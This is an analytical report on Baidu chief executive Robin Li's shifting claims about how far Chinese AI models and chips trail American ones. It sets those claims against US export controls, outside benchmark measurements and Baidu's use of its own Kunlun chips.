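# Robin Li on the US–China AI gap, chip export controls and compute limits

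## Robin Li, Baidu and the US restrictions on AI chips

Robin Li (Li Yanhong) is the co-founder, chairman and chief executive of Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine and released the chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023. Since then he has commented regularly on how Chinese AI compares with American AI, and he treats the gap in models differently from the gap in chips. The model gap is how far the best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones, in time or in test results. The chip gap is how far the AI chips that China can make or buy trail the best American designs, often counted in product generations. US export controls act on the chip gap by restricting the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. Most of what Li says bears on how much the chip gap then holds back Chinese models and products.

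### Li and his company

Li went to the United States for graduate school in 1991. A professor there warned him against AI, saying he would never find a job in it, Campbell (2026) reports in *Baidu’s Robin Li on China’s Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*, which draws on an interview for TIME magazine. Li founded Baidu as a search company in 2000. Baidu began using machine learning to help rank search results around 2010, and Li dates its serious investment in AI to 2012.

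Baidu now has a business at nearly every stage of AI. Its subsidiary Kunlunxin designs the Kunlun chips, its cloud division rents out computing power (compute), and its researchers train Ernie, a family of large general-purpose models known as foundation models. Products built on these include the search app, office and storage software, "digital humans" that sell goods in live video, and the Apollo Go robotaxis. The Baidu app had 604 million monthly users in September 2026, and the robotaxi service had reached 30 cities by October, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's quarterly results.

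Advertising paid for all this, and it is shrinking. Online marketing revenue was 13.1 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, down 19% from a year earlier, according to the Russian trade publication ServerNews' *Baidu полагается на производство ИИ-чипов Kunlunxin на фоне запретов США* (2026). The year-on-year fall reached 22% in the third quarter, according to Radar Digital's *Baidu* (2026). Revenue from renting out compute is growing. In the third quarter, AI cloud infrastructure revenue rose 94% from a year earlier to 8.2 billion yuan, out of Baidu's total of 30.8 billion, according to Yicai's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026). Within that business, revenue from renting out GPUs (the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells) grew 191%. AI applications earned 2.6 billion yuan, about the same as a year earlier.

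Li's remarks on chips carry weight because this spread of businesses keeps him well informed about the controls, but he is hardly neutral. Baidu buys AI chips, designs them, rents them out and is responsible for the products that run on them, so he sees the effect of a shortage at several points. He also has conflicting interests. Baidu's cloud and model teams would gain from access to the best Nvidia chips, while Kunlunxin gains when Nvidia cannot sell in China. According to ServerNews, Dou Shen, who runs Baidu's cloud group, told investors in August 2026 that customers were increasingly looking for domestic chips and that Baidu was working on a stock market listing for Kunlunxin.

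### Training and inference

Much of what Li says about chips depends on a distinction between two uses of compute. Training creates a model from data by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters. The system runs a batch of text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, works out how each parameter contributed to that error, adjusts them all slightly and moves on to the next batch. Leading models are trained on trillions of words this way. The job is too large for one chip, so thousands of chips share it and exchange results at every step, and the slowest chips and connections limit the speed of the whole run. A developer can make up for weak chips by using more of them, but that means more traffic between chips, more breakdowns and a longer run.

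Inference is running the finished model, whose parameters no longer change, to answer users. One user's question does not depend on another's, so an operator can spread the work over many small groups of chips that don't need to communicate with each other. Inference also needs less memory. A common training method keeps roughly 16 bytes for each parameter, while a finished model needs 2 bytes or fewer. Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview, which Baidu released in November 2026, has 280 billion parameters. At those rates, a model of that size takes up about 4.5 terabytes during training and at most 0.56 terabytes in use.

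A chip too slow or too poorly connected to train a leading model can therefore still serve one, though it will usually need more electricity for each answer. Tencent was already planning for this in November 2023, when its president, Martin Lau, said the company would try to move much of its inference to weaker chips and keep the strong ones for training, according to TMTPost's *Baidu Says Chip Reserves Can Power its AI Chatbot*. Baidu's engineers have since used an automated research system to rewrite the code that runs Ernie 5.5 Flash on a domestic chip, the Kunlun P800, and the best version produced text about 6.2 times as fast as the starting code. That figure comes from a sponsored article, Caixin's *财报公告* (2026), and compares versions of the code on the same chip, not the P800 with an Nvidia chip.

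At the Baidu World conference on 12 November 2026, Li said that demand for compute used to come mainly from training but now comes from both training and inference, Caixin reports. He expects inference to drive demand for AI chips in the long run. If he is right, weaker chips are good enough for a growing share of the market, which would benefit Baidu because it designs such chips.

### A stack of four layers

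Li usually describes AI as a stack of four layers. On a call with investors in November 2023, he said that Baidu's "four-layer AI architecture" would help it soften the effect of the US controls. In his TIME interview in November 2025, he listed the layers from the bottom up as chips, frameworks, foundation models and applications. A framework is software that developers use to build and train models, and it translates their instructions into operations that a chip can carry out. Baidu's framework, PaddlePaddle, competes with the American frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow.

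A year later, Li replaced frameworks with cloud infrastructure in his list. Speaking to business leaders in Shenzhen on 17 November 2026, he named chips, cloud infrastructure, large models and applications, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Baidu CEO says AI investment must deliver profits to avoid bubble* (2026). The new list fits Baidu's accounts better, since renting out compute is now its fastest-growing large business, but Li may only have chosen terms that a general audience would recognise.

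The stack still has chips at the bottom and applications at the top, and these two layers matter most here. Because chips and models are separate layers, Li can say that China is well behind on chips but close on models. Because applications sit on top, he can argue that most of the value should arise there, whoever makes the chips. But separating the layers this way leaves out how strongly they depend on each other. A chip shortage limits how much model training a developer can do two layers up.

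### The US controls and Beijing's response

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the export controls. It has changed them often, and not always in the same direction:

- October 2022: BIS began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates from this month a steady expansion of the controls, "albeit in fits and starts".
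- October 2023: BIS widened the rules to catch chips such as the H800, which Nvidia had slowed down to stay within the 2022 limits. Baidu and Tencent both told investors the next month that they had chips in stock.
- April 2025: the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the tighter limits. Three months later it let them resume, as Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, recounts.
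- 8 December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the legal news site JD Supra.
- 15 January 2026: BIS put the announcement into a rule.
- 19 November 2026: a new BIS rule took effect against the remote use of American chips by Chinese companies.

Under the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the H200 still requires a licence, but officials consider each application on its merits instead of presuming they will refuse it. The change covers chips with a "total processing performance" (speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers the chip works on) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X also qualifies. The seller has to certify that American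 customers will not wait longer because of the exports, and its shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips before export. Even with a licence, a buyer of the H200 would get an older design, because Nvidia has since followed its Hopper generation with Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

After Washington gave permission, the Chinese government vetoed purchases by Chinese companies, according to ServerNews, and Nvidia told investors it had no confidence that China would let any of the chips in. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been only "minimal exports" of the H200 to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

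The block then loosened a little in August, when the first H200s reached Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, under import licences that China granted case by case. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia then booked $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in its third quarter, according to a Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The Chinese veto was therefore not complete. Still, China refused most H200 deliveries, according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) in Technopolis News, a small outlet. The article cites the Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise, who thinks the Chinese government wants companies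 to depend less on Nvidia and buy more from domestic chipmakers.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia abandoned the arrangement. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China, and its forecasts include no further revenue from them.

Chinese companies could also get American compute by renting it abroad, but Washington moved to restrict that the same week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as keeping Chinese users from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries. Under the rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12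 million points of total processing performance, counted across linked sites. That equals about 570 chips at the January rule's ceiling, a small number for training a leading model. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also makes it harder for a chip factory to show that a design from an unapproved company falls outside the controls, which could affect Chinese firms such as Baidu that design AI chips but need someone else to make them.

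Renting chips may have mattered more to Chinese AI companies than buying them. Technopolis News asserts that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bans from export to China. An export lawyer it quotes says the training may have taken place in data centres abroad. The claim about every leading model is sweeping and deserves some caution. If it is even partly true, though, American chips helped keep the gap between US and Chinese models small in recent years, and the November rule will test how much they helped.

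At the start of December 2026, Baidu cannot count on new Nvidia chips, because Nvidia has stopped selling them to China regardless of what Washington permits. Chinese companies will also soon find it harder to rent large amounts of American compute overseas. In June 2026, the Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) named Baidu as a Chinese military company. The listing has few immediate legal effects, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China's military* (2026), and Baidu (2026) rejects it as unjustified.

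### Where Li makes his statements

Li has discussed these issues in four settings, each with a different audience. On quarterly investor calls, he speaks to analysts and shareholders. Baidu's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, where misleading investors carries legal risk, so he is probably careful in what he says about chip supplies, though he also has an incentive to reassure investors. Other executives, including Dou Shen, also answer questions on these calls, so not every statement comes from Li.

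Speeches to staff, such as one in May 2023, are meant to set priorities and motivate people. A chief executive may be blunter with employees about a rival's lead, or more rousing about catching up.

Li's interviews with foreign media reach readers who know little about Baidu, some of whom make policy. The fullest is his conversation with TIME, which the magazine condensed and edited. TIME published it in January 2026, ten days after the H200 rule, but Li spoke in November 2025, before Trump had announced any H200 sales.

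Li is often selling when he speaks at conferences. Baidu launches products for customers and developers at Baidu World. In Shenzhen, he addressed business leaders from many countries at the CEO summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. He gave that talk hours before Nvidia told analysts that it had stopped shipping to China, and two days before the rule on remote access took effect.

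## How far behind Li has said Chinese models are

Since 2023 Li has described the model gap as two months, as nonexistent, and as "not that far". These answers are not directly comparable because he has used "gap" in three senses: how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best one today, the difference in test results on a given date, and the chance of ever catching up.

One of these measures can change while another stays the same. Suppose the best American model gains 12 points a year on some test. A Chinese model six months behind then scores 6 points lower. If American progress doubles to 24 points a year and the Chinese model stays six months behind, the difference in scores grows to 12 points. The chance of catching up depends on how fast the follower improves relative to the leader. A follower two months behind draws level in a year if it makes 14 months' worth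 of the leader's progress in that time. If it only matches the leader's pace, it stays two months behind.

### Two months, and then "maybe never"

Baidu presented Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, three and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The presentation was a scripted video, and Baidu lost $3 billion in market value, according to Taylor (2023), in *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut*. Within weeks, Li said the gap between the two chatbots was "maybe two months at most", as quoted in The China Project's *How good is Ernie, China’s answer to ChatGPT?* The quote probably comes from an interview with the Chinese business news site 36Kr, which the article lists among its sources.

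It is unclear which version of ChatGPT Li was measuring the two-month lag from. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two days before Ernie Bot's debut, so "ChatGPT" could mean the original chatbot or a much stronger one. The China Project describes a post on the Chinese forum Zhihu by an early tester who thought Ernie was better than the older GPT-3.5 at mathematics. The tester gave Ernie 65 points out of 100, against 90 for GPT-4, and found its help with code rudimentary. These are one person's scores, but they suggest that two months was at best a fair estimate of Ernie's lag behind GPT-3.5.

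In a speech to staff on 4 May 2023, Li said that quoting his two-month figure alone took it somewhat out of context, according to a transcript that Tencent carried. In the interview, he had immediately added that what mattered was how long Baidu would need to close the gap, not the two months themselves. He said that might be very soon or never.

This statement is about the chance of catching up, and it is much less reassuring than the headline figure. Li told staff that the outcome depended on their effort, how well they carried out their plans and whether the company's organisation and culture could adapt. He said that none of Baidu's 40,000 people was a native of the AI era, and that years of working on PC and mobile products had fixed their habits of thought. He was speaking to motivate them, and in the same speech he boasted that Baidu had beaten Google, Meta and Amazon to a ChatGPT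 rival. The warning still seems sincere, because he gave specific reasons for it, all about Baidu.

### Claims to have caught up

Five months later, at the Baidu World conference on 17 October 2023, Li presented Ernie 4.0 and said it was "not inferior in any respect to GPT-4", according to Bloomberg's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023). This time he used the model live, asking it about buying property, setting it mathematics problems and having it write a novel set in the world of ancient martial arts.

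Li was comparing the models' abilities in October, and he claimed there was no gap. A few prompts chosen by Baidu cannot establish that. Baidu had made a similar claim in June, when it cited a state newspaper's test and said an earlier version of Ernie beat GPT-4 at several Chinese-language tasks. Even if Li was right in October, GPT-4 was already seven months old, so Baidu could have matched it and still been seven months behind OpenAI, or more if OpenAI had something better in development.

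By March 2024 Li had narrowed the claim to a single kind of task. He said on state television that Ernie 4.0 could write a poem in the *qinyuanchun* form, a classical pattern of 114 characters, but GPT-4 would fail. He said GPT would be "totally confused" about whether the first line should have four characters or five (TechNode, 2024). In the same interview he conceded that Ernie was "a little bit behind" GPT in understanding English, because Baidu had trained it on less English text.

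The two remarks are compatible because a model tends to be better in the language that makes up more of its training data. Ernie could well have led at Chinese verse and trailed in English. But writing in a verse form requires knowledge of one set of rules and is little evidence of skill at reasoning or coding. Many Chinese users were unconvinced. Che (2024) reports in *Baidu CEO says its AI model bests OpenAI's GPT-4* that Baidu's repeated claims to have matched or passed OpenAI had drawn criticism online. Li said that he was "not angry" about the comparisons with ChatGPT and hoped to change people's minds within a year.

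### The staff talk of September 2024

Li discussed the subject at greatest length in a question-and-answer session with Baidu employees that leaked in September 2024. Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024) gives an English text. When asked whether there were still barriers between large models, meaning advantages that rivals could not easily copy, Li said there were.

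Li said benchmark scores did not prove that new models had come closer to OpenAI's best. Every developer that released a model, he said, compared it with GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship at the time, and announced scores that were about the same or better in places. But developers guess what a test will ask and prepare for it, a problem known as overfitting, so two models can get similar scores but perform quite differently in use. Li said he did not allow Baidu's engineers to compete for places in the rankings.

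Li also said that, beyond their scores, models differ in understanding, generation, logical reasoning and memory, and in the cost and speed of their answers. If two models give equally good answers, he said, the slower one is the worse product. He argued that the ceiling for such models is very high, so developers that can invest for years, or for more than a decade, will get further ahead of the rest, and the differences between models will grow.

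Li said that being 12 months ahead or 18 months behind was not that important, but that a company that always stayed 12 to 18 months ahead of its competitors would be "invincible". He said even a constant six-month lead might win 70% of the market, leaving rivals with 20% or 10%. He probably meant that a lasting lead matters much more than the gap at any one time.

Li does not compare China with the United States anywhere in this text. Yet *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S* (Sun, 2024) attributed to him, in its headline, the view that the gap was unlikely to narrow, and added that he expected the gap between Chinese models and OpenAI's to widen. Sun's reading has some basis, because Li said other models had failed to reach the standard of OpenAI's best model, and many of the developers announcing near-equal scores were Chinese. But Li's prediction was about models in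 general, so a Chinese developer could have been among those that pulled away, and Li presumably hoped it would be Baidu.

Li also had a commercial reason to make the argument. At the time, Baidu kept Ernie's parameters private and sold access to it, while rivals released open-weight models that anyone could download for free. If all models were about equally good, customers had little reason to pay for Ernie. Li's point about overfitting is still sound, but it weakens his own 2023 claims as much as his competitors'.

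### "Not that far behind"

In a November 2025 TIME interview, Li spoke about China as a whole. Asked whether the country still relied on American chips, he said that it did and put the chip gap at a few years. On models, Campbell reports, he thought that "we're not that far behind". He gave no figure for models and named no test. Since he had just measured the chip gap in years, he probably meant that Chinese models were behind by clearly less time.

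He also gave a reason to doubt that China would take the lead, saying that Baidu "probably cannot match the investment of Google and OpenAI in training models". He thought American companies were focused on building the most powerful models, while Chinese developers had to work on efficiency because they lacked the best chips. He rejected the idea of a single ranking because he expected no model to be best at everything.

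That appears to be his most recent estimate. Li made several public statements in November 2026, and accounts of them contain no newer estimate. At Baidu World he talked about how companies should reorganise around AI, according to 第一财经's *李彦宏再谈AI转型的坑 组织效率与资源分散挑战* (2026). His statement on the third-quarter results was about Baidu's AI revenue, according to 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026). At the APEC summit in Shenzhen he warned of a bubble if companies did not turn AI into profits, according to TechNode's *Baidu’s Robin Li warns of AI bubble risk* (2026).

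Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree and another speaker on Li's panel in Shenzhen, said that China still had gaps in cutting-edge AI models, computing infrastructure and talent, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026).

| Date | Audience | Li's claim | Meaning of "gap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Readers of a Chinese interview, probably 36Kr's | Ernie Bot is at most about two months behind ChatGPT | Lag in time |
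| 4 May 2023 | Baidu staff | Baidu may close the two months soon, or never | Chance of catching up |
| 17 October 2023 | Baidu World conference | Ernie 4.0 is in no respect inferior to GPT-4 | Difference in ability on one date |
| March 2024 | State television viewers | Ernie 4.0 beats GPT-4 at a classical verse form and is slightly behind in English | Difference in ability, by task |
| September 2024 | Baidu staff | Models differ more than their scores suggest, and the differences will grow | Difference in ability and cost, and chance of catching up |
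| November 2025 | TIME readers | China is "not that far behind" on models | Probably lag in time, without a figure |

### What outside measurements show

Epoch AI, an American research group, has measured the lag. It combines results from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and checks how much earlier an American model reached the level of the best Chinese one. In January 2026 it estimated that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The two-month lag Li gave in spring 2023 is half the shortest in that range. His "not that far behind" of November 2025 is accurate if seven months counts as not far, and seven months is short compared with the "few years" he gave for chips.

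Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, compares the results of the best American and Chinese models at the same date. At the end of 2023, the American lead was 17.5 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 31.6 points on HumanEval, a test of programming. Those gaps were large for a time when Li was claiming equality with GPT-4, although such comparisons can miss closed models that few outsiders have tested. A year later, the leads had shrunk to 0.3 and 3.7 points.

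This narrowing counts against Li's September 2024 prediction that differences would grow, at least between the two countries' leading models. But part of it occurred because once the best models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, there is little room for one to beat another. The AI Index also uses a public site where people vote between two anonymous answers to the same prompt. On that measure, the American lead fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, and was 2.7% in March 2026. These votes measure which answers people like, and those may not be the ones that solve a hard problem.

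The US government has found a wider gap on practical work. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones on 19 tests. The results were closest on general knowledge, but the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. In May 2026, the centre judged a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind the leading American models. The Commerce Department also writes the export controls, so it has an interest in the result, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

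The evidence therefore supports Li's warning about test scores better than his claims to have caught up. The gap looks smallest on tests that developers have had years to prepare for and on votes about short answers, and larger on long practical tasks. None of these figures covers the American models of late 2026. If American developers have sped up since the spring, a lag of seven or eight months now means a bigger difference in what the models can do than it did then.

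### Ernie's place among Chinese models

These measurements concern China's best models, which are no longer necessarily Baidu's. In October 2023 Bloomberg described Baidu as a leader among the local companies racing to build such systems, so a claim about Ernie was then nearly a claim about China's best models. By March 2025 ByteDance and the start-up Moonshot had overtaken Baidu's chatbot, and Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek had won more recognition, according to Fortune (2025). Baidu was then launching a reasoning model, Ernie X1, which it compared with R1, a model from its Chinese competitor DeepSeek.

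So when Li said in November 2025 that "we" were not far behind, he was relying partly on what his rivals had achieved. He claimed less for Baidu's own Ernie 5.0, released that month. Campbell reports him saying that Baidu "didn't try to be everything for everyone" and had trained the model for the skills its own products need, such as following instructions and writing sales scripts for digital humans. Li also said the model had been rated first for creative writing. A model trained this way could serve Baidu well and still do poorly in a general ranking.

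Baidu has also started releasing open models, as its rivals do. Li told staff in 2024 that open models had no advantage in commercial use, but Baidu opened Ernie 4.5 in June 2025 and released the parameters of Ernie 5.5 Flash Base on 6 November 2026. Industry observers attribute the 2026 release to competition from DeepSeek and others, according to ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026). Baidu trained the model on 33.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Only 14 billion of its 280 billion parameters are active for each token, which keeps down the cost of running it. Outsiders can test this model themselves, which was much harder with Ernie 4.0.

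Baidu's newer AI products are well behind the leading Chinese apps in popularity. 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao had 419 million monthly users in September 2026 and led the research firm QuestMobile's ranking of AI apps. Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Tencent's Yuanbao came next, and Baidu's office assistant was tenth. The ranking covers only apps built around AI, which excludes the main Baidu app, where hundreds of millions of people see AI answers in their search results. User counts also don't measure model quality, since a popular app can run on a mediocre model. The case that Ernie has fallen behind other Chinese models is therefore based more on its standing with users and developers than on a direct comparison of abilities.

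Li has attributed some lost time to how Baidu organised its work. At Baidu World in November 2026, he said that Baidu had at first let each business department train its own models, which proved inefficient, and had later given the job to a dedicated team, 第一财经 reports. He had warned staff about this kind of obstacle in May 2023.

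## What Li has said about chip restrictions, and what happened

Li gave his most detailed account of the export controls in November 2023, on an investor call about a month after the US tightened them. He was reassuring about Baidu's next year or two but much less so about Chinese AI in the long run.

### The investor call of November 2023

Li said the new rules would have a limited effect on Baidu in the near term. The company had a substantial reserve of AI chips, enough to keep improving Ernie Bot for "the next one or two years" (Fan, 2023, *US chip export rules to have limited impact on Baidu*). This is his most testable claim about the controls, but it is a loose forecast because how long a reserve lasts depends on how much compute each new model needs, which was rising quickly.

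Li next said that inference needs less powerful chips, so the reserve and "other alternatives" would be enough to run many AI applications for Baidu's users. His claim is sound about the quality of chips needed, but not necessarily about the number, because every additional user adds to the work. Li wanted millions of applications, and success on that scale could use up a stock of weaker chips, just as training uses up powerful ones.

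Li was blunter about the long run. He said difficulty in getting the most advanced chips would "inevitably" affect the pace of AI development in China, and that Baidu was therefore looking for alternatives, which he admitted were not as good as the best American chips. TMTPost notes that he did not name them. They probably included Huawei's Ascend 910 series, which Baidu had reportedly adopted late in 2023, and Baidu's own Kunlun II, according to Tom's Hardware's *Baidu admits US sanctions on Nvidia and AMD GPUs*. Li said Baidu had also adapted PaddlePaddle and Ernie to work better with different types of chip. Without that work, a company whose software is written for Nvidia chips cannot easily switch suppliers.

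Li's confidence about the near term was typical of companies that had stocked up on chips, but not all Chinese companies shared it. Tencent said it had enough Nvidia H800 chips for at least two more generations of its Hunyuan model. Alibaba called off a full spin-off of its cloud business and warned that the controls might "materially and adversely affect" that unit's services and contracts, TMTPost reports.

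### Fewer models

Li also thought China was building too many foundation models. At an event in Shenzhen that month, he called constantly redeveloping them "an enormous waste of social resources" (Confino, 2023, *Building AI models is an ‘enormous waste of social resources’*). He compared large models to operating systems, saying developers need only a few and can build many applications on them. By one estimate, Chinese developers were working on more than 130 large language models at the time (Lim, 2023, *Baidu reveals expectations-beating earnings and touts its new ChatGPT-like AI models*).

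On the November call, Li said the chip shortage could force these models to consolidate. A developer with no chip reserve cannot train a competitive successor, so it has to merge, give up or build on someone else's model. Baidu had a reserve and sold access to Ernie, so it stood to gain from consolidation.

Three years later, new models had not become scarce. Li said in November 2026 that they had appeared almost every day in the first nine months of the year, according to Xinhua's *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”，判断AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026). This doesn't settle whether he was wrong, since one developer can release many models, and small teams can modify an open-weight model without training their own from scratch. Li still expects only a few foundation models to survive, but when he told TIME this in 2025, he based it on how the desktop and mobile internet had consolidated and did not mention chips.

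### The call of February 2024

Three months after the first call, Li repeated that the reserve would last one or two years, which moved the latest date in the forecast from November 2025 to February 2026. He said that in the long run Baidu "may not have access to the most cutting-edge GPU". Tom's Hardware reports that he also said Baidu's software was efficient enough that "the user experience will not be compromised".

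Li went further than in his November statement by saying that Baidu's software and researchers would let it use less advanced chips efficiently for training as well as inference. He called that a "unique competitive advantage over our domestic peers". The analyst had asked about Baidu's ability to keep up with global peers, but Li did not say whether the restrictions would put it at a disadvantage to them, according to Data Center Dynamics.

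The omission is important because Chinese rivals face the same limits on chips. Better software could well put Baidu ahead of them, but not ahead of an American company that has good software and better chips. "User experience" is also a modest standard, because someone searching for a recipe may not notice that the search engine's model trails the best in the world.

### How far software can make up for weaker chips

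The most direct way for software to get more out of a weak chip is to keep its arithmetic units busy. A chip's advertised speed assumes that these units are always working, but in practice they often wait for data from memory or from other chips. Engineers can reorder the work so that data arrives while the chip is still calculating. Baidu's sixfold speed-up of Ernie 5.5 Flash on the Kunlun P800 came from this sort of tuning, although one attempted change, replacing specialised communication code with a general-purpose version, made the model 14% slower, according to Caixin.

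Developers can also reduce the amount of computation a chip has to do. A standard model compares each new token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. Sparse attention compares it with only a selection of earlier tokens. Baidu says this technique, which it closely adapted to Kunlun chips, cut the inference cost of an Ernie model for search and complex tasks by more than 30%, according to Beijing Business Today's *百度要建AI新工厂* (2026).

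Finally, a company can connect more chips and use software to divide the work among them. Caixin reports that Baidu's cloud division has announced Tianchi, a system that links 1,024 chips, and plans to sell it in 2027.

All of these have limits. If a chip does useful work 30% of the time, perfect scheduling can make it at most a little over three times as fast. Memory also limits speed. Suppose a chip has to read 16 gigabytes of parameters to produce one token. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, whose memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, can read them at most 100 times a second. Nvidia's B300, whose memory delivers 8 terabytes a second, can read them at most 500 times a second. An operator can increase total output by answering several users with each reading, but software cannot make the memory deliver data faster.

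Adding chips helps least in training, because the extra traffic between them leaves more of their arithmetic units idle, according to Epoch AI's study of Huawei's plans. The study also found that Nvidia's software is more mature than Huawei's and makes fuller use of its chips, so software probably widens the gap for now. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes software for Chinese chips as prone to bugs and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. They can train on Chinese chips, but at a higher cost.

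Li's claim therefore holds up better for inference than for training. American developers can use clever methods such as sparse attention too, and if they do, the difference in chips remains.

### Did the reserve last?

Taken literally, the forecast came true, as Baidu kept improving Ernie for two years. It released Ernie 4.5 and the reasoning model X1 in March 2025, upgraded both the following month and unveiled Ernie 5.0 that November.

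It was not a hard test, however, because "improving" sets no minimum pace. Several Chinese competitors under the same controls overtook Ernie in those two years. Baidu also did not have to rely on the reserve alone, since Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H20 until April 2025 and Baidu was adding chips of its own design. On the results call in November 2025, Li described Baidu's infrastructure as "a diverse mix of domestic and international high-performance computing resources", according to StatementDog's *百度 (BIDU) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Baidu was still using foreign chips when the two years ended, but it is impossible to say how much of its computing ran on them.

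Baidu's Kunlun chips are the best evidence that it had found an alternative. In April 2025 Li said that a cluster of 30,000 third-generation P800s could support the training of models like DeepSeek's, according to Business Recorder's *Baidu says domestic tech will shield AI push from US curbs* (2025). This does not show which chips trained Ernie 5.0. There is stronger evidence that Baidu uses Kunlun chips for inference. By November 2025 P800 clusters handled most of the inference for its large models, according to an article on the Chinese portal NetEase. This fits Li's 2023 view that weaker chips would be good enough to run models.

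Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025. On Baidu's May call, Dou Shen, the head of its cloud group, said that domestic chips and "increasingly efficient homegrown software" would form a strong foundation for long-term innovation in Chinese AI, Business Recorder reports. Shen was more optimistic than Li had been in 2023, when Li said that restrictions would inevitably affect Chinese AI in the long run. Both statements can be true, since an industry can innovate with domestic chips and still move more slowly than it would with better ones. Shen also runs the business that rents out Kunlun chips, so he had a business reason to praise them.

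#### The 16.2 billion yuan write-down

In the third quarter of 2025, just as the two years were ending, Baidu wrote down long-lived assets by 16.2 billion yuan. A company does this when it no longer expects to recover the value recorded for the assets in its accounts. The charge turned what would have been a profit of 2.6 billion yuan into a loss of 11.2 billion.

In explaining the write-off, Baidu did not say that it covered the company's reserve of Nvidia chips. Haijian He, the chief financial officer, told investors that the assets belonged to Baidu's core business, which excludes its video service iQIYI. They included "existing infrastructure that no longer aligns with current computing efficiency requirements", according to StatementDog's transcript. He said the assets were not limited to this infrastructure, and he did not break down the total or name any make of chip. When an analyst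 asked for the reasons, he said that Baidu was investing faster in the latest AI computing technology and that some of its existing assets no longer met today's standards.

At least part of the write-down was therefore for ageing computing equipment, which could mean Nvidia chips, early Kunlun chips, ordinary servers or the buildings and power systems around them. A write-down doesn't mean Baidu switched the machines off, but it does show a weakness in any plan to rely on a reserve of chips. Chips in a data centre lose value over time because newer ones do the same work with less electricity, and a company that cannot buy the newest foreign chips has fewer ways to replace them.

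### Two or three generations behind

In his November 2025 TIME interview, Li measured the chip gap in product generations as well as years, saying China was "probably two, three generations behind the U.S." He was "not so worried" about the restrictions, because the applications built on top would create the value, but he added that he would "very much like to get access to the most advanced Nvidia chips", Campbell reports. That wish is hard to reconcile with the idea that software makes up for everything, and Li expressed it even though his own company sells a competing product.

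Outside estimates support his figure. Epoch AI compared Nvidia's chips with those of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. It found that Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. That puts Huawei about four years behind, and Nvidia has released two generations of chips since the H100. Epoch expects the lag to stay at three to four years until at least 2030.

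By this measure the 950 is weaker than Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, which reaches about 0.76 of an H100. Many of the 910C's processing dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, reportedly came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The 950 relies much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and Huawei shrank the dies, probably because smaller ones are less likely to contain a defect.

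A lag in years also understates the difference in total compute, which depends on how many chips each country can make as well as how good they are. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much total compute as Huawei. Epoch AI's longer study gives the figures behind that estimate.

| Measure | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of a leading chip in four-bit arithmetic, in quadrillions of operations a second | 2 (Ascend 950) | 13.5 (B300) |
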